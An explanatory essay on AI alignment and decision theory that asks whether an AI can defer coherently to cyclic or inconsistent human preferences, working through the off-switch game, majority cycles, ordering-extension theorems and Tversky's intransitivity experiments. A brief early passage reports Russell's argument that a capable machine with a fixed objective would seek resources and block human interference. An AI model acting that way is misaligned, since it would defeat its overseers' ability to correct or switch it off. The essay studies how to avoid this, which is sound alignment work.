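# Can an AI defer coherently to inconsistent human preferences?

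## Preferences, cycles and the demand that an AI defer

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want them to. Much of the field describes what people want as preferences between outcomes. On this view, a well-aligned system brings about the outcome a person prefers where it can. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), a paper critical of this approach, describes it as dominant in both theory and practice, though sometimes under the names "reward" or "utility". The approach leads naturally to a demand that the AI defer, meaning that its preferences should follow the human's in some way that needs spelling out. This demand is hard to meet when one person's preferences are inconsistent or when several people disagree.

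In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell gives an example of the first kind of trouble. A robot offers its owner a pineapple pizza, but the owner prefers plain. The owner also prefers sausage to plain, and pineapple to sausage. By switching each time as instructed, the robot returns to pineapple, which the owner again rejects in favor of plain, and the owner still hasn't eaten.

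Russell concludes that an AI can satisfy only the consistent part of a person's preferences. If the owner prefers any of the three pizzas to no pizza, the robot can satisfy that preference by serving any of them. But whichever one it serves, the owner has plainly stated a preference for another that was available, so the robot is not deferring to the owner on that pair.

### Preference relations and utility functions

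A preference relation, written x ≽ y, holds when a person regards option x as at least as good as option y. The person strictly prefers x to y, written x ≻ y, when x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not. When both hold, the person is indifferent between x and y, as most people are between a pizza cut into six slices and the same pizza cut into eight.

A relation is complete if it ranks every pair of options, allowing ties. The pizza owner's preferences are complete because the owner can compare any two toppings. A relation is transitive if x ≽ y and y ≽ z together imply x ≽ z. The owner's preferences are not transitive, because the owner prefers sausage to plain and plain to pineapple, but pineapple to sausage. These preferences form a cycle, a chain of strict preferences that returns to its start: sausage ≻ plain ≻ pineapple ≻ sausage. A coherent ordering is a relation that is both complete and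 transitive, so it cannot contain a cycle.

Being acyclic (having no cycles) is a weaker property than being transitive. Suppose the owner keeps the first two preferences but is indifferent between pineapple and sausage. Transitivity still fails, because it requires the owner to prefer sausage to pineapple. But there is no longer a cycle, so the robot can serve sausage knowing that the owner wouldn't prefer any other pizza.

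Whether a choice is good also depends on the menu, meaning the set of options on offer. When preferences among three pizzas are circular, every menu of two has a best option, but the menu of all three has none.

A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for strictly preferred options and equal numbers for options between which the person is indifferent. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preference relation is complete and transitive. The circular owner can't have one, because it would require u(sausage) > u(plain) > u(pineapple) > u(sausage), so u(sausage) would have to be greater than itself. If the relation is complete and transitive, we can construct a utility function by scoring each option by the number of options (itself included) that it is at least as good as. For someone who ranks sausage first, plain second and pineapple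 last, the scores are 3, 2 and 1.

Those numbers show only the order of the person's preferences; 100, 2 and 1 would describe the same person. The gaps between the numbers start to matter when the person chooses between gambles. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences over gambles obey certain axioms, including transitivity, the person chooses as if maximising expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. If sausage has a utility of 10, plain 6 and pineapple 0, the person is indifferent between a plain pizza for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of sausage and a 40% chance of pineapple. Russell says AI has been, in many ways, the project of building machines that are rational in this sense.

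Russell accepts that humans break the axioms in systematic ways, but thinks it reasonable to suppose that an adult has roughly consistent preferences over whole future lives. He suggests that someone shown two detailed enough films of lives they might lead could say which they prefer or that they are indifferent. This test concerns completeness, the ability to compare any two options. A person could pass it for every pair of films and still have circular preferences over three of them, as the pizza owner does. Russell also offers a weaker assumption, that adults can recognise a catastrophic future when someone spells it out for them, which he considers enough for avoiding catastrophe. That assumption is much safer, but it gives an AI little guidance on anything short of catastrophe.

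### Why anyone wants an AI to defer

The obvious alternative is to write down a goal and have the machine pursue it. Russell calls this the standard model of AI, and he objects that people are bad at writing down goals. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) gives an example from Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford. Programmers gave self-driving cars the goal of avoiding collisions, and while driving in San Francisco she has often been stuck behind one that had stalled in the street to avoid hitting something like a drifting plastic bag.

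If a weak machine has the wrong objective, people can notice and rewrite it. Russell worries about machines more capable than their makers. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), he compared giving such a machine the wrong objective to setting up a chess match between it and humanity that humanity would lose. His essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* explains that a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective has reason to acquire resources and block interference, because interference would leave the objective unmet.

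So he proposes three principles for a different kind of machine:

1. Its sole objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is its ultimate source of evidence about them.

The second principle makes the machine deferential, because a machine that is unsure what people want has something to gain by checking with them. It would have no reason to ask permission if it believed its objective already captured everything they want.

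An AI that prefers x to y because a human does ranks x above y among the outcomes it could bring about on that human's behalf. It need not share the human's tastes. Russell imagines a robot that learns to predict what a vegetarian family wants to eat and cooks no meat in their home, but would cook meat for the carnivores next door if they borrowed it for a dinner party.

### The off-switch game

Russell and his colleagues turned the argument for deference into a small formal model, the off-switch game. It is one of what they call assistance games, in which a robot tries to maximise a human's payoff without knowing what the payoff is. In this game, a robot named Robbie is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for a human named Harriet. Robbie does not know what the booking is worth to her, all things considered, and treats every value between −40 and +60 as equally likely. It can book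 at once, drop the matter (worth 0), or explain the plan and wait for Harriet to approve the booking or switch Robbie off.

Booking at once is worth the average of the range, (−40 + 60)/2 = 10. Dropping the matter is worth 0. If Robbie waits, Harriet will approve the booking when its value to her is positive. Positive values take up 60 of the 100 units in the range, so she approves with probability 0.6, and the average value in those cases is 30. In the other 40% of cases she switches Robbie off and the value is 0. Waiting is therefore worth

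0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

Waiting is worth 8 more than booking at once because Harriet's veto prevents an expected loss of 8, which is a 40% chance of a bad booking multiplied by an average loss of 20. Waiting would still be best if Robbie were more pessimistic and the range ran from −60 to +40. Dropping the matter would then be better than booking without asking, but waiting would be better than either, with an expected value of 0.4 × 20 = 8.

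More generally, let u be the unknown value of the action. Acting is worth E[u], the expected value of u, and doing nothing is worth 0. Waiting for a human who knows u and chooses well is worth E[max(u, 0)], which is always at least as much as either. It is strictly more than both whenever Robbie gives some probability to a good outcome and some to a bad one. In Quanta Magazine's summary, Robbie will prefer to let Harriet decide unless it is completely certain what she would do.

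Russell acknowledges that the incentive has limits. If asking takes up Harriet's time, Robbie asks less often; in the hotel case it should stop asking once the value of her lost time exceeds 8. If Harriet makes mistakes, Robbie has less reason to listen. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whatever the stakes. Waiting is then worth 18(1 − e) − 8e, or 18 − 26e, which falls below 10 once e passes about 0.31. Russell's example is a self-driving car on a freeway carrying a naughty two-year-old. Few people would want the car to let the child switch it off.

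The calculation also makes a less visible assumption that matters more here, which is that Harriet's preferences fit one utility function. It gives the booking a single number, which Harriet knows and Robbie does not, and every quantity in it is an average over the possible values of that number. In the basic version of the game, Russell also assumes that Harriet acts on her preferences. If there are three hotels instead of one, and Harriet's preferences among them run in a circle, Robbie can still ask her about any pair and get a sincere answer. But it cannot find three numbers that agree with all three answers, so the calculation has no values to average.

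More observation will not help an AI fit a utility function to circular preferences. Economists commonly infer preferences from choices. If someone is offered two pizzas and takes the ham and cheese, economists conclude that the person prefers it. This method compares two options at a time, so when a person's preferences among three options are circular, it yields three conclusions that no utility function can combine. Russell describes a related failure, in which Robbie is certain that Harriet values paperclips at between 25 and 75 cents each, when she actually values them at 12 cents. Robbie eventually becomes certain that the value is 25 cents, the closest one it had not ruled out. Russell's remedy is to give some probability to every logically possible preference. That remedy is unavailable for circular preferences within the game, because Robbie's hypotheses are payoff functions over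 the options, and no payoff function can represent circular preferences.

Robbie could get around this by treating one of Harriet's answers as a slip, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* cites versions of the model that allow for imperfectly rational humans. But Robbie can't tell from the circle alone which answer was the slip, since dropping any one of the three leaves the other two consistent. Robbie could instead describe the options more finely, so that "sausage after turning down plain" counts as a different outcome from "sausage after turning down pineapple". This may remove the contradiction, but it also gives up the simple idea that Harriet has preferences among three hotels or three pizzas.

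### A hundred people

It would be tempting to put all this down to muddled individuals. But a circle can also arise among people who are each perfectly consistent. Say that 100 people share one AI, which has to choose among three policies, A, B and C. Of these people, 45 rank A first, then B, then C. Another 20 rank B first, then C, then A. The remaining 35 rank C first, then A, then B. Each of them has a coherent ordering. Comparing the policies two at a time gives:

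| Comparison | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 45 + 35 = 80 | 20 |
| B over C | 45 + 20 = 65 | 35 |
| C over A | 20 + 35 = 55 | 45 |

Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This is a majority cycle, and the AI faces the same problem as the pizza robot. If the AI picks A, 55 people would rather have C. If it picks B, 80 would rather have A, and if it picks C, 65 would rather have B. No policy is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others head to head. The cycle arises even though nobody in the group made a mistake.

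Russell does not expect one set of values to suit everybody. Replying to an essay by Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema Magazine, he proposed that machines learn a separate model of each person's preferences, billions of them if need be. Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI* also prints Russell's answer on what to do when the models conflict. Russell says there will have to be trade-offs, whoever makes the choice, and gives the example of a simple utilitarian AI that adds up everyone's utilities. Adding always produces a coherent ordering, because sums are numbers. Because the ordering is coherent, it must go against at least one of the three majorities in the table. Adding also requires a common scale for measuring different people's utilities, which their rankings do not provide. Russell himself lists how a machine should act for more than one person among the open problems of his approach.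 Other aggregation rules (procedures for turning many people's preferences into one ranking or one choice) have their own drawbacks, and Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, published in 1951, shows how general the difficulty is.

Harriet's circular preferences and the group's both make it hard for the AI to defer while keeping a coherent ordering, and either requirement could be relaxed. "Defer" could mean matching every pairwise preference, matching only a favourite when there is one, or something weaker still. The AI might also do without a coherent ordering, but an agent with circular preferences risks becoming a money pump, paying for trade after trade and ending up with what it had at the start. Which forms of deference can a coherent ordering satisfy, and for which human preferences?

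## Versions of the deference condition and when a consistent ordering can meet them

A coherent ordering can match all of a person's strict preferences exactly when those preferences contain no cycle. Matching the person's ties as well is impossible in more cases, while respecting only an overall favourite is always possible. An AI that is unsure what is good for the person and treats their answers as evidence also runs into cycles, but only when it combines the answers.

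### Pairwise deference and its neighbours

Write x ≻ₕ y when the human strictly prefers x to y, and x ≻ₐ y when the AI does. An AI satisfies pairwise deference if

x ≻ₕ y implies x ≻ₐ y, for all options x and y.

The implication holds in only one direction. If Harriet, the human in the off-switch game, has never compared two hotels or considers them equally good, Robbie the robot may rank them in any way.

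This condition applies to the AI's ranking, so it differs from obedience. The pizza robot could have obeyed its owner all night, because each order concerned only the pizza on the table at the time. The problem arises when we want the robot to have a single ranking of all three pizzas that agrees with everything the owner has said. An order can also fail to match a preference for simpler reasons, as when Harriet orders the cheap hotel because she doesn't know that a better one costs the same.

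Pairwise deference also differs from leaving the decision to Harriet. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) uses "deference" to mean that an AI leaves certain decisions to humans even when it believes it understands better what is right or what they will later prefer. Such an AI doesn't need to rank the options it hands over, so circular preferences pose no logical problem for it. But Harriet still has to choose, and if she is asleep when the last room is about to be taken, Robbie has to choose for her. *ARCHES* also warns that too much deference of this kind could lead to catastrophic errors.

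Requiring the AI to share the human's utility function is stronger than requiring pairwise deference. Suppose Harriet's utilities for sausage, plain and pineapple pizza are again 10, 6 and 0, and Robbie's are 10, 2 and 0. They rank the three pizzas identically, so Robbie satisfies pairwise deference over pizzas. But if gambles also count as options, Robbie fails it. Both of them value a coin toss between sausage and pineapple at 5, so Harriet would rather have the plain pizza and Robbie would rather toss the coin.

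If Robbie and Harriet both maximise expected utility and the options include every gamble over the three pizzas, pairwise deference requires Robbie to share Harriet's utilities, up to the choice of zero and unit. Given her utilities, Harriet switches from plain to a gamble between sausage and pineapple once the chance of sausage passes 60%. Robbie has to follow her on both sides of 60%, so it switches at 60% too. Plain is therefore 60% of the way from pineapple to sausage on both of their utility scales.

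### Why cycles are the only obstacle

Suppose the human has cyclic preferences, x₁ ≻ₕ x₂ ≻ₕ … ≻ₕ xₙ ≻ₕ x₁, and an AI satisfies pairwise deference. The AI then has the same cycle. If its ordering were coherent, its strict preferences would be transitive, so the cycle would imply x₁ ≻ₐ x₁. Nothing can be strictly better than itself, so the ordering is not coherent.

An AI can therefore satisfy pairwise deference towards the pizza owner only if its own preferences are circular. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) gives a reason not to want such an AI. People often choose intransitively, even in cycles, while agreeing that preferences ought to be transitive. An AI that matched their choices would copy their lapses instead of serving their interests.

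Reward models, which are trained on human comparisons to give each AI output a single score, can't represent a cycle either. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) assumes that each individual's preferences contain no cycles, on the ground that aligning an AI with even one person would otherwise be impossible. That reason is correct if alignment means pairwise deference, but a consistent ordering can meet some weaker conditions even when a person's preferences are cyclic.

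Now suppose the human's strict preferences are acyclic. They may still have gaps, which the proof fills in two steps. The first step takes the transitive closure ≻*, where x ≻* y means that a chain of strict preferences leads from x down to y. This relation is transitive because two chains joined end to end make a longer chain. Because there are no cycles, no chain leads from an option back to itself, so ≻* is a strict partial order. The second step uses a theorem that Edward Szpilrajn published in 1930. *Compatible extensions and consistent closures* (2017) states that any strict partial order on a set extends to a strict total order, which ranks every pair without ties. The AI can adopt this total order because it is coherent and contains all of the human's strict preferences.

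With finitely many options, we can build the ordering one option at a time. At least one option has nothing above it, since otherwise we could keep moving from each option to a better one until we repeated one, which would be a cycle. We put one such option at the top, remove it, and repeat with the remaining options to fill the next places. With infinitely many options, Szpilrajn's theorem guarantees that an ordering exists, but because it relies on the axiom of choice, it doesn't provide a way to write the ordering down.

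Say Harriet has told Robbie that she prefers hotel A to B, B to D, and C to D, and nothing else. The closure adds A over D. Of the 24 strict rankings of four hotels, three fit what she said:

- A, B, C, D
- A, C, B, D
- C, A, B, D

All three place A above D, though Harriet never compared those two, but they disagree about where C stands relative to A and B. In general, the closure contains everything that pairwise deference forces on the AI. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) includes a corollary that if a transitive relation does not already rank b at least as high as a, some coherent ordering extends it and places a strictly above b. Robbie can therefore rank C above or below A, and Harriet's preferences so far give it no reason to prefer either ranking.

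Preferences are harder to keep acyclic as a person compares more options. If someone has a strict preference on every pair of three options, 6 of the 8 possible patterns are acyclic. With five options, 120 of 1,024 are, and with ten, about one in ten million. People don't answer at random, so cycles are less common than these figures suggest, but a single mistaken answer is often enough to create one. Suppose a person with a consistent ranking of ten options is asked about all 45 pairs, and one answer is reversed. If the two options are neighbours in the ranking, as they are in 9 of the pairs, the answers are still acyclic. Reversing any of the other 36 creates a cycle, and no coherent AI can then match all 45 answers.

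### Keeping ties

Suppose three hotels, A, B and C, are identical except that they cost £100, £104 and £108. Harriet ignores differences of less than £5, so she is indifferent between A and B and between B and C, but she prefers A to C. This is her only strict preference, so there is no cycle, and Robbie satisfies pairwise deference with any ranking that puts A above C.

Suppose Robbie must also be indifferent between two options whenever she is. It then needs a utility function with u(A) = u(B), u(B) = u(C) and u(A) > u(C). No utility function can satisfy all three conditions, because the two equalities imply u(A) = u(C).

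In 1976, the economist Kotaro Suzumura proved that a preference relation has a complete and transitive extension exactly when it is Suzumura-consistent. An extension keeps every strict preference and every tie. A relation is Suzumura-consistent if no chain of the form x₁ ≽ x₂ ≽ … ≽ xₖ ends in an option that the person strictly prefers to x₁. Harriet's preferences over hotels violate this condition, because C ≽ B ≽ A and yet A ≻ C. *Single-crossing dominance* uses Suzumura's theorem in its proofs.

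Half of the proof works like the acyclicity argument. An AI that copied a chain that violates consistency would need u(x₁) ≥ u(x₂) ≥ … ≥ u(xₖ) > u(x₁), which is impossible. For the other half, two options belong to the same group if a chain of weak preferences runs from each to the other. Consistency rules out strict preferences within a group, so the AI can treat its members as equal. The groups form a partial order, which Szpilrajn's theorem extends to a full ranking.

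Every transitive relation is Suzumura-consistent, and every Suzumura-consistent relation is acyclic. Transitivity and Suzumura consistency differ only for people who leave some pairs unranked. If Harriet ranks every pair and satisfies Suzumura's condition, then x ≽ y ≽ z implies x ≽ z, so her preferences are transitive. In that case, an AI that keeps both her strict preferences and her ties must have the same ordering as she does.

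An AI probably should not keep every tie. In the hotel case, Robbie does better by ranking the cheapest first, because Harriet's ties reflect differences too small for her to bother with, and her one strict preference shows the direction of those differences. If she valued two hotels exactly equally, any improvement to one would make her strictly prefer it to the other. An AI that matched such preferences would have to treat the original hotels as nearly equal anyway, much as gambles determined Robbie's utility for plain pizza.

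A looser condition requires only that the AI regard x as at least as good as y whenever the human does. A coherent ordering can meet this condition whatever the human's preferences are. If those preferences contain a cycle, the AI ranks all the options in it as equal. The drawback is that this turns strict preferences into ties, and an AI that was indifferent between all options would meet the condition for any human. The table compares the three conditions.

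| Human's preferences | Keep strict preferences | Keep strict preferences and ties | Keep weak preferences only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ≻ B, B ≻ C, C ≻ A | Impossible | Impossible | Possible only by tying all three |
| A ~ B, B ~ C, A ≻ C | Possible, for example as A, B, C | Impossible | Possible only by tying all three |
| A ≻ B, B ≻ C, A and C unranked | Possible only as A, B, C | Possible only as A, B, C | Possible, with or without ties |

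(The symbol ~ stands for indifference.)

Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, states a "deference principle" for an aligned AI that also tolerates cycles in the human's preferences. The paper is mainly a proof of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Li applies the theorem to alignment by defining an AI whose preferences over gambles satisfy all the theorem's axioms and which serves a human whose preferences may not. The AI should prefer p to q if, whenever the human prefers q to some gamble r, they also prefer p to r.

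When the human is consistent, this comes close to ordinary pairwise deference. But Li's condition never applies to any two of the pizza owner's three pizzas. Each pizza in the cycle beats exactly one other, and no two beat the same one, so no pizza beats everything that another one beats. The owner's views about gambles can't change this, because the condition must hold for every gamble and a single exception among the pizzas rules it out. Li describes the principle as one of respecting clear human preferences, and perhaps preferences inside a cycle are not clear. Still, the owner clearly prefers sausage to plain when those are the only two pizzas left, and the principle on its own would allow a robot to serve plain.

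### Deferring only to favourites

Top-choice deference looks like a weaker condition. If the human prefers x to every alternative on a menu, the AI must prefer x to every alternative on that menu. If the human has no such favourite, the condition requires nothing of the AI for that menu. The condition's strength depends entirely on which menus it covers.

Suppose the deference condition covers only the full set of options. At most one option can beat all the others. If there is one, the AI can meet the condition by ranking it first and the rest in any order, even if the rest form a cycle. If a cycle leaves no such favourite, as with the three pizzas, the condition requires nothing, and all 13 possible rankings of the pizzas (counting those with ties) satisfy it. One of those rankings puts pineapple first, and a robot with that ranking would serve pineapple to an owner who had just asked for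 plain.

Now suppose that it covers every menu, including menus of two. On the menu {x, y}, preferring x to every alternative just means preferring x to y. Top-choice deference then implies pairwise deference, and the reverse holds too, so a coherent AI can satisfy it exactly when the human's strict preferences are acyclic. (The equivalence takes for granted that a person's preference between two options stays the same whatever else is on the menu, which decoy effects put in doubt.)

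It is tempting to exempt menus of two and keep the larger ones, but this doesn't work either. Add a burnt pizza that the owner likes less than the other three, and consider menus of three or more:

- From sausage, plain and burnt, the owner's favourite is sausage, so the AI must prefer sausage to plain.
- From plain, pineapple and burnt, it is plain, so the AI must prefer plain to pineapple.
- From pineapple, sausage and burnt, it is pineapple, so the AI must prefer pineapple to sausage.

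Adding a pizza that nobody wants brings the cycle back, so restricting the condition to larger menus helps only where no such filler is available. Restricting it to the menus that the AI will actually face is more promising, provided somebody can predict them. The cycle causes no problem for a robot that will only ever see all three pizzas together, but a pizzeria that sometimes runs out of one topping or another can present the robot with every pair in the cycle.

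The AI could also use a rule for choosing from each menu instead of a single ordering. For instance, it could pick the owner's favourite from every menu that has one, and sausage when all three pizzas are available. Two results in economics identify when choices like these could have come from one coherent ordering.

Amartya Sen's 1971 version applies when the chooser faces every finite menu, and it has two requirements. First, if someone chooses x from a large menu, they must be willing to choose it from any smaller menu that contains it. Second, if they find x and y equally acceptable on one menu, they must accept both or neither on any larger menu. The robot breaks the first requirement because it takes sausage from the full menu but pineapple when only sausage and pineapple are available. Choosing a different pizza from the full menu wouldn't help, because each pizza loses to one of the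 others when only those two are available.

Marcel Richter's 1966 condition works for any collection of menus, however incomplete, and takes account of chains of choices. The robot takes sausage when plain is available, and plain when pineapple is available, so its choices indirectly rank sausage at least as high as pineapple. Under Richter's condition, if it ever accepts pineapple when sausage is on offer, it must accept sausage too. But when offered those two, the robot takes only pineapple. This violates the condition on menus of two alone, so the robot's choice from all three doesn't matter. The robot can respect every favourite, but no coherent ordering can produce its choices.

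### Treating the human's answers as evidence

An expected-utility maximiser such as Robbie can treat what Harriet tells it as evidence about u(x), the value of hotel x to her. Robbie satisfies conditional deference if, having learned that she prefers x to y, it expects x to be better:

E[u(x) | x ≻ₕ y] > E[u(y) | x ≻ₕ y].

Suppose Robbie begins with six equally likely hypotheses, one for each strict ranking of hotels A, B and C. It scores a hotel 3 for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third, and it assumes that Harriet's answers match her true ranking. When it learns that she prefers A to B, it keeps the rankings ABC, ACB and CAB. A's expected score is (3 + 3 + 2)/3, or about 2.67. C's expected score is 2, and B's is about 1.33. Robbie now expects A to be better than B, as it should.

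By symmetry, Robbie would also defer if it learned only that Harriet prefers B to C, or only that she prefers C to A. Robbie can have all three dispositions at once without contradiction, even though the three answers together form a cycle.

Robbie can't defer to the three answers jointly. Once it has learned all of them, it has a single probability distribution, which gives each hotel one expected value. Joint deference would require the first hotel's expected value to be higher than the second's, the second's higher than the third's, and the third's higher than the first's, which is impossible whatever Robbie believes about Harriet.

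With the hypotheses above, Robbie can't learn all three preferences. After Harriet says "A over B" and "B over C", only the ranking ABC remains, and under that ranking she would never say "C over A", so Robbie gives that answer probability zero. If she says it anyway, Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, requires dividing by zero. The same problem arises for any AI whose hypotheses are all utility functions and which assumes that people always answer in line with them, because it gives a person with circular preferences probability zero from the start.

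Robbie can avoid this by allowing for mistakes in Harriet's answers. Suppose she has a 10% chance of getting each answer wrong, independently of the others. Three of the six rankings disagree with one of her circular answers, and the other three disagree with two. The probability of hearing this cycle is then 4.5%, so Robbie can update on it normally. After the update, every hotel has an expected score of 2. Robbie is coherent again but hasn't deferred, because Harriet expressed three strict preferences and Robbie ends up with none.

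### Total trust

Philosophers have worked out when one can defer to somebody else's estimates in every decision. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) examines how a person's opinions should relate to those of an expert, such as someone better informed. The obvious rule, adopting the expert's probabilities once you learn them, fails when the expert is modest, meaning less than certain that their own opinions deserve deference. Once you learn that a modest person's opinions are the expert ones, you know something that the expert doesn't, so you can't simply copy their probabilities.

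Dorst and colleagues propose that you defer to an expert when you would rather have any decision made with the expert's opinions than with your own, a principle they call Value. In one of their models, there are two possibilities, a and b, which you think are equally likely. One expert is 90% confident of a if a is true, and 80% confident of b if b is true. If a correct bet on a or b wins 1 and an incorrect bet loses 1, this expert always wins, so letting the expert bet for you is worth 1, while betting yourself is worth 0 on average. Someone who is 80% confident of whichever possibility is false would always lose, so letting them bet for you is worth −1.

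They then prove that Value is equivalent to a condition on estimates, which they call total trust. Write 𝔼(X) for the expert's estimate of some quantity X, and E for your own. You totally trust the expert if

E[X | 𝔼(X) ≥ t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and every threshold t.

If you learn that the expert's estimate is at least t, then yours is at least t as well. Applying this to the difference between two quantities, X − Y, with a threshold of zero, gives a principle about comparisons:

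E[X | 𝔼(X) ≥ 𝔼(Y)] ≥ E[Y | 𝔼(X) ≥ 𝔼(Y)].

If Robbie takes your place, Harriet takes the expert's, and X and Y are the values of two hotels, this is conditional deference with "at least as good" instead of "better". Robbie can meet it for all pairs of hotels and remain coherent because the expert's estimates are averages under one probability distribution. These averages are numbers, so comparisons based on them can't be circular. Robbie could totally trust Harriet if her comparisons came from a single set of estimates, but circular comparisons can't come from one.

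*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) applies this theory to AI with the roles reversed, so that a human decides whether to delegate decisions to an AI. Both maximise expected utility, and the human is uncertain what the AI believes and values. Under Theorem 3.4, she should be willing to delegate every decision in a sufficiently rich range exactly when the AI would share every strict preference between two acts that she would have after learning its beliefs and values, whatever those turn out to be.

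This has the form of pairwise deference, except that the AI has to match the preferences the human would have if she knew its beliefs and values. Herrmann and colleagues derive this match from her willingness to delegate, whereas a deference condition would impose it. Suppose that, knowing the AI's beliefs and values, she would prefer a, but the AI prefers b. Then she can face a decision between two plans, one that chooses a if the AI has those beliefs and values and one that chooses b. If the AI has any others, both plans lead to the same third act. The AI picks the plan with b, and she would have done better to choose for herself, so there is at least one decision she shouldn't delegate. The proof also assumes, among other things, that the AI is certain of its own beliefs and values and that the range of acts is rich enough to contain such plans.

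That richness matters, just as the choice of menus did for top-choice deference. In another of their examples, the human faces a single bet on rain at an unknown price x. The bet returns 1 − x if it rains and −x if it doesn't. She thinks rain is 50% likely. The AI shares her values and will be either 60% or 40% confident of rain. She regards it as badly underconfident, because she is sure that it will rain whenever the AI is 60% confident and sure that it won't whenever the AI is 40% confident. She should delegate this bet whatever the price. At prices between 0.4 and 0.6, the AI buys exactly when it is going to rain, and at other prices it does what she would have done without its advice. But if the price is 0.9 and the AI is 60% confident, it declines a bet that she would take if she knew its opinion. So she can rationally delegate every bet of this kind to the AI even though she disagrees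 with it about some of them.

Herrmann and colleagues accept that real agents rarely maximise expected utility and note that neural networks may have non-transitive preferences. They defend assuming that agents do maximise it partly by arguing that if delegating everything requires near-perfect alignment between two ideal agents, it will be no easier with less ideal ones. Their theorem is harder to apply to a human with circular preferences, because she has no utility function with which to compare delegating a decision and making it herself. The half of the theorem about matching preferences could still be applied to her directly, but if her preferences were still circular once she knew the AI's beliefs and values, no AI that maximised expected utility could match them.

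## One person whose preferences cycle or change with wording

A cycle in someone's answers doesn't prove that their preferences are circular, because a single slip can make a consistent person look circular, and people often answer the same question differently when asked twice. Psychologists have spent more than fifty years trying to separate real cycles from noise. The evidence that preferences change with the wording of a question is clearer, and these changes create an even more basic conflict for an AI that defers.

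### Gambles that produce cycles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky set out to produce cycles on purpose. He offered people pairs of gambles from this set, each of which paid the prize or nothing:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
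| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The cards gave the prize in figures but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so people could easily see a 25-cent difference in prize but not a 1/24 difference in probability. Tversky predicted that some people would ignore small differences in probability and choose between neighbouring gambles by the prize, but would go by probability when the gambles were far apart. Someone who does this prefers a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but also e to a.

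Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took part in a preliminary session, and the eight who showed signs of this pattern came back for five weekly sessions. Each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%. Tversky counted someone as preferring the gamble they chose more than half the time. By that standard, six of the eight had intransitive preferences, and his statistical test confirmed the result for five.

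The students were unaware of this, and when Tversky explained transitivity to them, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it. One student accurately described choosing by the prize when gambles were close and by probability when they weren't. When asked whether this might produce intransitive choices, he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure.

The experiment shows that cycles can be produced, but Tversky did not claim to measure how common they are. He chose both the people and the gambles to produce cycles. When he gave a single session to 36 other students, 13 met his screening criterion on the original gambles. Only 6 met it when he doubled the gaps in probability, and 8 when he narrowed the gaps between prizes.

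### Cycles or changes of mind

In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found an error in Tversky's statistical test. With a corrected test, only one of the eight students had a significant violation. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), also objected to Tversky's definition of a preference. They describe a student who regularly lets his adviser choose between two meeting places. She picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two-thirds of the time. She chooses whichever place is closer to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days, so her ranking is consistent on any given day.

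This is the majority cycle from the example of the hundred people, with days instead of voters. Tversky's majority standard would count the adviser as intransitive, so Regenwetter and colleagues use another test. Write P(x, y) for the proportion of times that someone chooses x over y. If the person always chooses from some transitive ranking, though not always the same one, then

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1, for all options x, y and z.

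To see why, suppose someone prefers x to y 90% of the time and y to z 90% of the time. Both preferences must hold together at least 80% of the time, and whenever they do, the person prefers x to z. Choosing x over z only 70% of the time would break the rule, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is more than 1. The adviser's choices satisfy the rule, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1.

The student in Tversky's experiment breaks the rule. He chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% and a over e 15%, and 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15. But each proportion comes from only 20 choices, and Regenwetter and colleagues' test gives a 34% probability that a deviation this large would arise by chance. Six of the eight students broke the rule somewhere, but only one did so significantly. Regenwetter and colleagues also checked 107 data sets that pooled many people's choices. Of these, 12 broke the rule and 4 did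 so significantly, about what chance alone would produce.

They also ran their own version with 18 unscreened students. It used Tversky's gambles with larger prizes, a second set with equal expected values, and a third with prizes such as books and coffee. Of the 54 data sets, two showed significant violations, and both came from the same person.

If most apparent cycles are like the adviser's, the problem for an AI is milder than it looks. An AI that asks her on a Monday gets a consistent ranking it can adopt. But if it pools her answers over a term and keeps the majority preference for each pair, it attributes to her a cycle she never had. It could avoid this by learning that her ranking depends on where she teaches, though if a ranking changed with moods or passing thoughts, the cause might be much harder to find.

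Passing the test doesn't show that someone's preferences are transitive. A person could have circular preferences every day, in one direction half the time and in the other direction the other half, and still pass. They would choose each option in each pair 50% of the time, and 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is well below 1. In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) criticises the assumption that people sample a ranking afresh for every choice. He contrasts this with assuming that a person keeps the same preferences through a block of questions and makes occasional errors. Researchers can then examine which answers occur together, which would expose the person who cycles in both directions.

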